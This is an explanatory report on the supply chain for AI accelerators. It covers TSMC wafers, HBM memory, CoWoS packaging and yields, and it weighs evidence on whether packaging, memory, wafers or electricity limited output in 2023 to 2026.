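# Supply chains for AI chips: foundry, substrate and memory bottlenecks

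## What goes into an AI chip, and who makes the parts?

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work in those companies' data centres. All three companies design their own chips and pay a few manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, to make the parts and join them together.

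Demand has strained these few suppliers since about 2023. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), estimated that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $22 billion on AI chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), concluded that chip production was replacing electricity as the main limit on how fast AI companies can add computing power. Manufacturers cannot expand quickly because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

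The parts are easiest to understand by following one accelerator from start to finish. Nvidia's B300, sold as Blackwell Ultra, is a sensible example for late 2026 because its successor, Rubin, has only just arrived. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October, while Blackwell Ultra sales kept growing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In April, the market researcher TrendForce forecast in *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) that the Blackwell generation would make up over 70% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments for the year. Choosing Rubin instead would make little difference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch*, it also has two processor dies and 288 GB of stacked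 memory, though both are of a newer generation.

### The processor wafer

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Five firms make about 90% of the world's blank wafers, according to 2025 market figures compiled in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on the AI supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026). The wafers for the B300 go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Over hundreds of steps, TSMC lays down thin films, prints patterns on them with light and etches away unwanted material. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A leading-edge wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory, or "fab".

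Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a "node". Labels such as "3-nanometre" identify the generation, not the size of every feature on the chip, as Market Business News explained in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The B300 uses a process that TSMC markets as 4-nanometre, which belongs to its 5-nanometre family.

The finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies, pieces of silicon that will each become a chip or part of one. The B300 needs two. Lithography machines can print only a limited area in one exposure, and Nvidia's H100 chip from 2023, at about 814 square millimetres, was already close to that limit. According to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026), Nvidia moved to two dies because it wanted a bigger chip than a single exposure could print.

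Large dies have a second drawback. Defects land at random on a wafer, and the bigger the die, the likelier it is to catch one. The share of dies that work is the yield, and a simple model of it is

yield ≈ exp(−defect density × die area).

If a single defect ruins a die, then at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90% for a die of 100 square millimetres, 67% for one of 400 and only 45% for one of 800. Large dies can have higher yields than this because designers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating component use gives a typical yield range of 50% to 85% at advanced nodes.

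Yield matters as much as factory size. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies like the B300's and 70% of them work. That gives 42 working dies, enough for 21 accelerators at two dies each. Foundries state their capacity in wafers per month, and a production line that finishes 10,000 of these wafers a month supplies dies for 210,000 accelerators. If yield falls to 50%, the same line supplies dies for only 150,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 640,000 wafers in the 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025, or a little over 210,000 wafers a month, for phones and all other products as well as AI. TSMC does not publish wafer counts by node, so Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from the node by an assumed price of $17,500 a wafer, then scaled up for other foundries. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed price.

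TSMC took 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That total includes revenue from many cheap chips made on old nodes. CNAS puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, the only kind that matters to an accelerator designer, at roughly 90%.

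### The memory

TSMC makes the processor dies, but other companies make the memory in their own fabs. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, is also made on 300 mm wafers and takes months to produce. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary DRAM modules can deliver it, so memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack DRAM dies, connect them with vertical wires that run through the silicon, and put a base die underneath to handle communication with the processor. A B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM3E, a generation of HBM. Each stack contains twelve DRAM dies, for a total of 96.

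Only three companies sell HBM in large quantities: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix in HBM. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* on the Korean news site iNews24, reported an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung took $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein inferred it from export statistics for the Korean regions where each company operates. A company can also gain revenue share without shipping more memory if it sells more of the new, expensive generation, HBM4.

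DRAM as a whole has a different ranking and a fourth sizable company. Samsung led the third quarter of 2026 with 38% of revenue, followed by SK hynix with 29%, Micron with 21% and China's CXMT with 9%, according to Counterpoint data in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

### Joining, mounting and testing

In Taiwan, engineers test the processor dies while they are still on the wafer and then cut the wafer up, which takes one to four weeks. In the process that TSMC calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS, the processor dies and the memory stacks are then placed side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that links them, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. CoWoS is a type of advanced packaging, and TSMC does about 90% of all advanced packaging, according to Akimitsu's 2025 figure.

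CoWoS capacity is also measured in wafers per month, but these wafers carry interposers, not processor dies. Two processor dies of 800 square millimetres and eight memory stacks, each 11 mm by 11 mm, cover about 2,570 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has roughly 67,900 square millimetres of usable surface. One wafer therefore has space for at most 26 such packages, and fewer in practice because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circular wafer. Epoch AI uses analysts' reports of 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025 and a projected 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026.

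Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because they usually waste good processor dies and good memory. Yields for the older variety of CoWoS are 95% to 99%. The B300 uses a newer, more complicated variety, for which Epoch AI assumes a somewhat lower yield.

The joined assembly then goes onto a package substrate, a layered board that spreads the interposer's tiny contacts out to the much coarser ones on a circuit board. Most high-end substrates use an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto, and Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main substrate manufacturers. The substrate is cheap compared with the parts mounted on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* groups it with the circuit board and final assembly as "auxiliary" costs, which together come to about $250 to $800 per accelerator, depending on the model.

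The last step is testing the finished package, on machines that mostly come from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. Including the earlier stages, a B300 takes roughly half a year to go from blank wafer to finished accelerator.

The later part of that schedule is uncertain. To match chips sold with parts used, Epoch AI has to assume how long before the sale TSMC completed the wafer. Its methodology uses 10 weeks, its FAQ gives 12, and another of its pages puts the making of the dies roughly 16 weeks before shipment. Under any of these estimates, a shortfall of processor wafers in one quarter reduces accelerator sales mostly in the next.

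Accelerators need other hardware to work, so server makers mount them on boards with ordinary processors, networking chips and cooling, and fit the boards into racks. Nvidia puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in one rack. It lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Dell among the companies adopting its data-centre design for Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest cloud companies needed about a month to bring their Rubin systems into production, half the time they had needed for the Blackwell generation.

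| Part or step | Leading supplier | Next suppliers | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% together | | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | None | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Foundry revenue, all nodes | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Q2 2026, TrendForce |
| Most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | | May 2026, CNAS |
| DRAM revenue | Samsung, 38% | SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | Q3 2026, The Korea Times |
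| HBM revenue | SK hynix, 50% | Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, about 90% | | 2025, Akimitsu |

### The smallest input sets the output

A B300 with no memory is worthless, and so is one with no interposer. Because every part is necessary, the number of accelerators that the industry can finish equals the smallest of the numbers that each input would allow:

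output = min(accelerators that the processor dies allow, accelerators that the HBM allows, accelerators that the packaging allows, …).

The binding constraint on AI chip production is the input that suffices for the fewest accelerators. Suppose that in one month the world's factories make enough processor dies for 300,000 accelerators and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 200,000, and can package 250,000. HBM then limits output to 200,000. Another 10,000 processor wafers would only add unused dies. More HBM would raise output, but only to 250,000, where packaging would become the constraint.

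The same rule applies to data centres, which need accelerators, buildings and electricity to run. The main constraint can differ from company to company. CNAS notes that Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had moved from power to chips.

A chokepoint is a step that very few suppliers control and that buyers would struggle to replace or bypass, even if it has capacity to spare. Suppose that in the same invented month, four equal firms make the HBM and a single firm does all the packaging. Packaging is the chokepoint, but it does not limit output, since the packaging firm could handle 50,000 more accelerators than the memory makers can supply with memory. A buyer who wants more accelerators should therefore spend money on memory. Someone planning for an earthquake or a blockade should look at packaging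 first, because losing one memory maker would cut output from 200,000 to 150,000, while losing the packaging firm would cut it to zero.

Akimitsu draws a similar distinction based on cost. When an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 1%. The paper's running example is gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts in some chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, and even a steep rise in gallium's price would barely change the price of a chip. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chips that need it. The argument applies to cheap inputs, which seem to include the package substrate. It does not apply to HBM, which Epoch AI estimates had grown to about two-thirds of an accelerator's component cost by the end of 2025, so a rise in its price adds substantially to the buyer's costs.

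The smallest-input rule is not strict, because companies can draw on stocks and designers can change how much of each part a chip uses. Stocks can cover a shortage for a while. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials on its books in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that much of the share meant for GPUs was HBM. As for design, the older B200 has two processor dies, like the B300, but 192 GB of memory instead of 288 GB. In the invented month, the HBM that limited Nvidia to 200,000 B300s would be enough for 300,000 B200s. Packaging, with capacity for 250,000, would then become the limit, even though no factory had changed its output.

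## How can one tell which part is holding back production?

Outsiders cannot directly observe which part is limiting production. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, the memory makers report HBM revenue only occasionally, and Nvidia does not publish how many accelerators of each model it sells. Analysts therefore use indirect evidence: how much of the world's supply of each part goes into AI chips, how prices move, and what buyers and suppliers say and do when they run short. All of this evidence can mislead. AI chips may use nearly all of a part that is easy to get, GPU rents can rise because electricity is scarce, and an executive may complain of a shortage in the hope that a supplier will build another factory.

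### Counting the parts

The most detailed estimate of the shares comes from Epoch AI's 2026 model, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. For each part, it divides the amount these four designers used in a quarter by the amount supplied worldwide.

Supply is the easier half to estimate. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer, which gives the 640,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family mentioned above. The same method gives about 445,000 wafers for the 3-nanometre family (N3) in the last quarter of 2025, at an assumed $20,000 each. Epoch AI's N3 count is 4% to 13% higher in each quarter of 2025 than the count by SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, perhaps because the true average price was above $20,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

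Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars to match Micron's estimates, which put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split those totals into quarters, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, if a supplier has $2 billion of HBM revenue and a fifth of the market, the whole market is worth $10 billion. By this method, the market grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

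Epoch AI estimates the number of parts used from accelerator sales, which it infers largely from company revenue. Parts go into an accelerator weeks before it is sold, so some of the parts behind one quarter's sales were used in the quarter before. For processor wafers the lag is 10 of a quarter's 13 weeks, so ten-thirteenths of the wafers are assigned to the previous quarter. For packaging and HBM the lag is eight weeks, which Epoch AI rounds to two-thirds of a quarter. The wafer lag starts when TSMC ships the wafers, because its wafer revenue counts only shipped wafers. The eight-week lag starts earlier in the packaging process, when a package enters the CoWoS line and begins to take up capacity.

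Sales figures also miss accelerators that designers have made but not yet sold. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of stock in January 2026: the $3.8 billion of raw materials mentioned above, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this to GPUs. Accountants record stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divides the dollars by an estimated manufacturing cost per chip to get a number of chips. It then has to guess which parts the chips already contain:

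- About half of the GPU raw materials, by value, are HBM.
- About 70% of unfinished chips have reached packaging and so contain memory, because packaging and the steps after it take up most of the time.
- Finished chips contain everything.

Epoch AI treats the other three designers differently. AMD had reported its sales for early 2026, which already include most of the chips that were unfinished at the end of 2025, so Epoch AI adds only AMD's unsold finished chips and its stock of HBM. Manufacturing partners hold Google's and Amazon's stock, so Epoch AI projects the next quarter's volumes instead. For example, Amazon's Trainium2 output rose from 210,000 to 335,000 chips a quarter during 2025, and Epoch AI projects 390,000 for the next quarter. Finally, it adds back accelerators that Nvidia and AMD could not sell because of export rules.

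Three formulas turn the number of accelerators into parts:

processor wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM dollars = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package has used up all three parts.

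### One million B300s

One million B300s can serve as an example. In its cost estimate for the older B200, Epoch AI assumes a die yield of 40% to 70%, most likely 60%, and an HBM3E price of $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. These values apply reasonably well to the B300 because it also has two dies of the largest printable size and uses the same TSMC process, as the hardware site Wccftech reported.

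At 60 dies per wafer, as before, one wafer supplies up to 30 accelerators. Epoch AI calculates the number of packages per CoWoS wafer from their footprint. A B300's dies and memory cover 2,570 square millimetres, equivalent to a square with 51 mm sides. Four rows of four such squares fit on a 300 mm wafer, giving 16 packages, compared with the 26 that area alone would allow. Epoch AI puts packaging yield for the B200 at 65% to 95% and reports that yields for this variety of CoWoS improved through 2025, so 90% is a fair value to use here.

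1,000,000 ÷ (30 × 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 61,700 processor wafers

1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.90) ≈ 69,400 CoWoS wafers

1,000,000 × 288 × $15 ÷ 0.90 = $4.8 billion of HBM

| Part | Needed for one million B300s | World supply, last quarter of 2025 | Fraction of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers (N3 and 5-nanometre families) | 61,700 | 1,085,000 | 6% |
| CoWoS wafers | 69,400 | roughly 200,000 | 35% |
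| HBM | $4.8 billion | $11.2 billion | 43% |

The CoWoS supply figure is a linear interpolation between year-end capacities. Making a million B300s would take a small share of the world's leading-edge wafers but more than 40% of one quarter's HBM supply.

Making the million chips takes 92,600 processor wafers at a die yield of 40%, but only 52,900 at 70%. Even the higher number is under a tenth of supply. Packaging yield matters more for the scarce parts. At 65%, the HBM bill rises to $6.6 billion because more than a third of the stacks are scrapped. If Nvidia sold the chips in the last quarter of 2025, about 47,500 of the processor wafers and $3.2 billion of the HBM would count towards the third quarter under Epoch AI's lags.

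### The shares in 2024 and 2025

CoWoS was the tightest part around the start of 2025. The four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter and 84% in the fourth.

By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM purchases rose. It stayed between 64% and 68% throughout 2024, then reached about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Nvidia's HBM use grew fastest, nearly tripling from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the world market roughly doubled. Much of Nvidia's increase came from more memory per chip, since a B300 carries 288 GB and an H100 carries 80 GB. New export controls also shut most Chinese buyers out of the market.

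The four designers took only about 7% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four combined.

Epoch AI's other pages give somewhat different figures. An earlier estimate put the four at over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM in 2025 and at 12% of wafers, and the launch announcement of May 2026 rounds the wafer share to 11% for 2024 and 2025. The figures above are from the methodology, which already draws on AMD's accounts for March 2026. Much of the gap comes from the choice of supply period. The earlier estimate assumed that TSMC makes the dies 16 weeks before sale, so it compared 2025's chips with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, when output was lower. Twelve per cent of those 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers is about 400,000, close to the 380,000 that is ten per cent of the 3.8 million made in calendar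 2025. The earlier estimate also assumed that only half of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging. A correction to the chip counts may also have contributed. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes.

To express uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times with different values for prices, yields and lags. Outside estimates mostly agree with the results. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For the CoWoS wafers that go into Google's chips in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 and Epoch AI 81,000, but JP Morgan counts everything ordered by Broadcom, Google's design partner, which may include chips for other companies. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the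 outside estimates come from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which Epoch AI also used for its capacity figures.

### When a share misleads

AI designers' high share of a part's output does not prove that the part is scarce. Chipmakers build CoWoS lines and HBM almost entirely for AI chips, so AI designers would take most of the output even in a glut. If TSMC doubled its CoWoS capacity and only AI designers wanted it, their share of what TSMC packaged would stay near 100%.

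This problem is worse for the HBM figure because its denominator is revenue, which counts only memory that somebody bought. If Samsung had left a production line idle for a quarter, the four designers' share would not have changed. The jump from about 66% in 2024 to 97% therefore shows that these companies displaced other buyers. The evidence that memory makers had nothing left to sell comes instead from SK hynix and Micron, which said they had sold out for the year.

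Epoch AI measures CoWoS use as a share of total capacity, so its figures include idle lines, but it doesn't count them separately. Everything its four chip designers did not use goes into a category called "Other", which can contain purchases by companies outside the model, such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei, as well as stock held by manufacturing partners, unused capacity, and error. "Other" made up 16% of CoWoS at the end of 2025 and could be any mixture of these. A large idle reserve is unlikely, because TSMC was still telling investors in the third quarter that CoWoS had sold out into 2026. The single percentage also averages two varieties of CoWoS that may have been in different positions. Industry reports that Epoch AI cites suggest that stocks built up in mid-2025 for CoWoS-S, the older variety, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, stayed tight.

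The estimates are also less reliable for single quarters than for the whole of 2025. For the full year, the simulation shows almost no chance that the four designers' estimated CoWoS use exceeded supply, and about a 5% chance for HBM. The 97% figure for HBM is for a quarter that Epoch AI flags as sensitive. Epoch AI's assumptions about Nvidia's raw materials add about $1 billion of HBM to that quarter's use, roughly 9% of supply. If HBM made up 30% of those materials instead of 50%, the 97% would drop by about four percentage points. The accounts date from 26 January 2026, so some of the parts in them probably belong to 2026. However, Epoch AI leaves out any HBM that Google's and Amazon's partners had stockpiled, which would raise the share. A range from the low nineties to 100% seems safer than 97%, and it leads to the same conclusion about 2025.

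A low share of wafers can also mislead, because it can mask a shortage in one family of nodes. AI designers took 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2025 and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, so wafers limited production less than CoWoS or HBM did. But the 10% covers two families of nodes, and the newest accelerators need only one of them, N3. These include Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. If all the wafers the four designers used in 2025 had come from N3, they would have made up about 27% of that family's output. SemiAnalysis expected AI chips to take about 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026. According to CNAS, N3 lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late that year.

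According to CNAS, TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Less of its capacity is therefore open to the highest bidder than the wafer count suggests.

### What GPU rents add

Prices help because they respond to a shortage whatever the cause of a high share. The most closely watched price in AI computing is the hourly rent that cloud companies charge for an Nvidia H100. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so this rent should gradually fall, and for a time it did. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) quotes an index by the data company Silicon Data that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

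H100 rental prices turned upward in 2026. Silicon Data's figure rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August, according to *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Silicon Data's competitor Ornn found a smaller rise for the H100, 35% from January to October, but 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts early in the year, and attributed it to a surge in demand for AI coding tools and fresh capital at AI companies.

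The level of H100 rents is much less certain than their direction. In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour by one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows advertised prices at 75 providers and finds that the median for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though newer, more expensive models joined that group during the period. CNAS wrote in May that H100 rents were higher than several years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Silicon Data's readings as quoted here, in which the August 2026 rent had only returned to about its September 2024 level. It is safer to say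 only that the H100 became more expensive to rent during 2026, on every measure that followed it through the year.

By the end of November, implied GPU rental prices were no longer all moving in the same direction. In the week to 28 November, they rose for the H100, H200 and B200 but fell 5.7% for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A one-week fall for one model is not enough to conclude that the market is easing.

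Rents have a more basic limit as evidence, because a customer who rents an H100 also rents the electricity, cooling and floor space, and a shortage of any of these raises the price. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives an example. The median on-demand rent of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 at the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and some 700,000 H200s reportedly sat in its stock. A shortage of powered data-centre space would produce both the higher rents and the unsold chips, since a company with limited room fills it with the newest chips. Buyers may also have thought the price too high for an old model, a possibility IFP leaves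 open. Nvidia also seems to have meant much of the stock for China.

Hardware prices avoid this confusion. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a card that fits in an ordinary workstation, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A workstation doesn't need a new grid connection, so a shortage of connections cannot explain the rise. The paper's sources attribute the rise to demand and the cost of memory. Identifying the scarce part requires looking at the prices of parts, which rose most sharply for memory. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025.

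### What buyers and suppliers say and do

CNAS lists sixteen public statements that executives made about shortages between October 2025 and April 2026. Seven of them, including those from Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, mention only a lack of supply or computing capacity, so they fit a power shortage as well as a chip shortage. The other nine mention chips, wafers or memory. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply, not electricity. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, cited memory in March.

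Executives have a stake in what they say about supply and demand. A buyer gains if suppliers build more than they otherwise would, and a supplier that reports overwhelming demand pleases its shareholders. Orders can also overstate demand. CNAS recounts that after the pandemic, customers who feared missing out ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated demand. In November 2025, Wei said demand for advanced wafers was about three times what TSMC could make, a figure that may include some duplicate orders. Two months later he told investors, "I want to make sure that my customers' demands are real".

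Actions that cost companies money are better evidence. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the lithography machines to go in them. Few companies would offer that for a part they could just order. IFP found that some TSMC customers have reportedly offered double the usual price for wafers. In March 2026, when it was unclear whether China would admit the H200, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from that chip to Rubin. If Nvidia had had spare wafers, it could already have raised Rubin output, so the switch suggests that wafers were short. But a company would also stop making a chip that it might not be able to sell, which weakens this evidence.

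A supplier can be sold out without being the bottleneck. IFP found that suppliers of all three inputs described themselves as sold out or badly stretched for 2026, but under the smallest-input rule only one input can limit the output of a given accelerator at a given time. Several suppliers can be sold out at once because buyers reserve parts long in advance and in matching quantities. Nvidia books packaging for as many accelerators as it hopes to build, so the packaging line is fully booked whether or not enough memory arrives. A full order book shows that a supplier has no spare capacity, but adding capacity there would yield more accelerators only if enough of the other inputs were available.

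The part that limits production can therefore differ between chip designers. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because Google could not get enough CoWoS packaging, while SemiAnalysis described packaging across the industry as "tight but easing".

### Electricity or chips

CNAS judges that electricity was the most common limit on new AI computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, and that chips became the main limit in 2026. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that HBM held back chip output in late 2025. Memory limited the number of accelerators as long as enough companies with spare power wanted every one Nvidia could ship, even while other companies waited for a grid connection. Which limit a company met first depended on its contracts, so Microsoft and OpenAI could name different limits within a few months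 of each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth".

The H100's falling rental price seems to conflict with the power explanation for those years, since a shortage of powered space should have made every installed chip more valuable. Most likely, the power shortage delayed the largest companies' plans for new sites, while smaller cloud companies still had H100s to rent out.

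A shortage of power can also lead to a shortage of chips. CNAS points out that companies order fewer chips when they expect to lack electricity, and chipmakers that see fewer orders build fewer factories. When the power arrives, there are too few chips, and a new fab takes years to build. Some of the 2026 chip shortage may therefore have begun as a power shortage. CNAS also warns that power might become the tighter limit again if the United States stopped American companies from putting chips in allied countries' data centres.

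Within chip production, the evidence supports this order:

| Period | Tightest part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | CNAS's judgement |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity (Epoch AI) |
| Second half of 2025 | HBM | Share near 97% in the last quarter (Epoch AI); suppliers sold out |
| 2026 | Leading-edge wafers and memory; packaging for some designers | Full N3 lines, prices and companies' conduct (CNAS, IFP) |

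The last row has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's quarterly shares stop at the end of 2025, so there is no comparable data for ranking wafers against memory in 2026. The ranking probably varies by chip. The B300 and Rubin both need a lot of HBM (288 GB each), but the B300's dies come from the 5-nanometre family, while Rubin also has to compete for N3 wafers.

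## Why are there too few leading-edge wafers?

TSMC sized its N3 lines mainly for phones and PCs. The big designers of AI accelerators then moved to N3 within about two years of one another, and TSMC could not build new lines as fast as orders came in.

### Why the designers arrived together

A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and does the same work with less power. TSMC promises that its A14 process, due in 2028, will use 25% to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre family (N2) at the same speed and be close to 20% denser, as Wei told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Accelerator designers need both improvements because their dies are already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print and many of their customers are short of electricity.

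AI chip designers still tend to let phone makers use a new process first, because a young process has more defects and a large die is more likely to contain one. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson yield formula gives a yield of 82% for dies of 100 square millimetres, but only 20% for dies of 800 square millimetres.

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, but the first version had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it gave, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the SemiAnalysis article behind the 60% figure quoted earlier. A later version, N3E, needs far fewer layers of extreme-ultraviolet printing and costs less to make. AMD, usually an early adopter, chose N3 for its MI350X. Google had its TPU v7 in production in 2025, Amazon began starting wafers for Trainium3 in early 2026, and Nvidia moved from Blackwell's 4-nanometre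 process to N3 with Rubin. Each company was replacing a product on its own schedule, and N3 was probably the best process that could reliably make large dies at the time.

Accelerators are only part of the new demand. The general-purpose processors, switch chips and optical-link signal processors in a Rubin rack also come from N3 wafers. Wei said in July that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had revived demand for general-purpose processors. TSMC was dividing its wafers to keep the supply of processors and accelerators in balance.

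Chiam and colleagues estimate that all these AI chips together will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Even if TSMC raised its total N3 output by half in 2027, phones, PCs and everything else would get about half as many wafers as in 2026, because their share would fall from about 40% to 14%.

Some phone designers were already planning to move from N3 to N2, though Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is making them move sooner. Both shares come from a model that uses estimated chip volumes. In April, TrendForce forecast a slow start for Rubin, which would push some 2026 demand into 2027.

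### What limits N3 output

TSMC's N3 output has grown. Each quarter the company publishes each node's share of its wafer revenue. The first-quarter shares below come from 周 (2026), *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, an article in a Taiwanese investment weekly.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's total revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| N3 share of wafer revenue | 25% | 30% | 33% |
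| 5-nanometre family | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N2 | none | 3% | 8% |

If wafers made up a constant share of total revenue, N3 sales grew by about 70% between the first and third quarters, while sales of the 5-nanometre family hardly changed. Some of the N3 growth reflects higher prices and the usual slow start to the year for phone chips, but much of it probably came from extra wafers. Some of those wafers came at the expense of older processes, because TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to N3, which leaves fewer tools for the family that makes the B300.

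Chiam and colleagues trace the limit on further growth to cleanroom space, the air-filtered halls where chips must be made because a speck of dust can ruin them. TSMC must finish a cleanroom before it can install machines there. Builders had finished TSMC's second Arizona fab by October 2026, but the company did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years.

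Once a hall is ready, lithography also limits output. A wafer goes through an extreme-ultraviolet machine once for every layer that needs one. Suppose a machine can print 90,000 wafer layers a month. It can support 3,600 wafers a month on a process that needs 25 such layers, or 4,500 on one that needs 20. The same machines can therefore produce more wafers with a simpler process like N3E.

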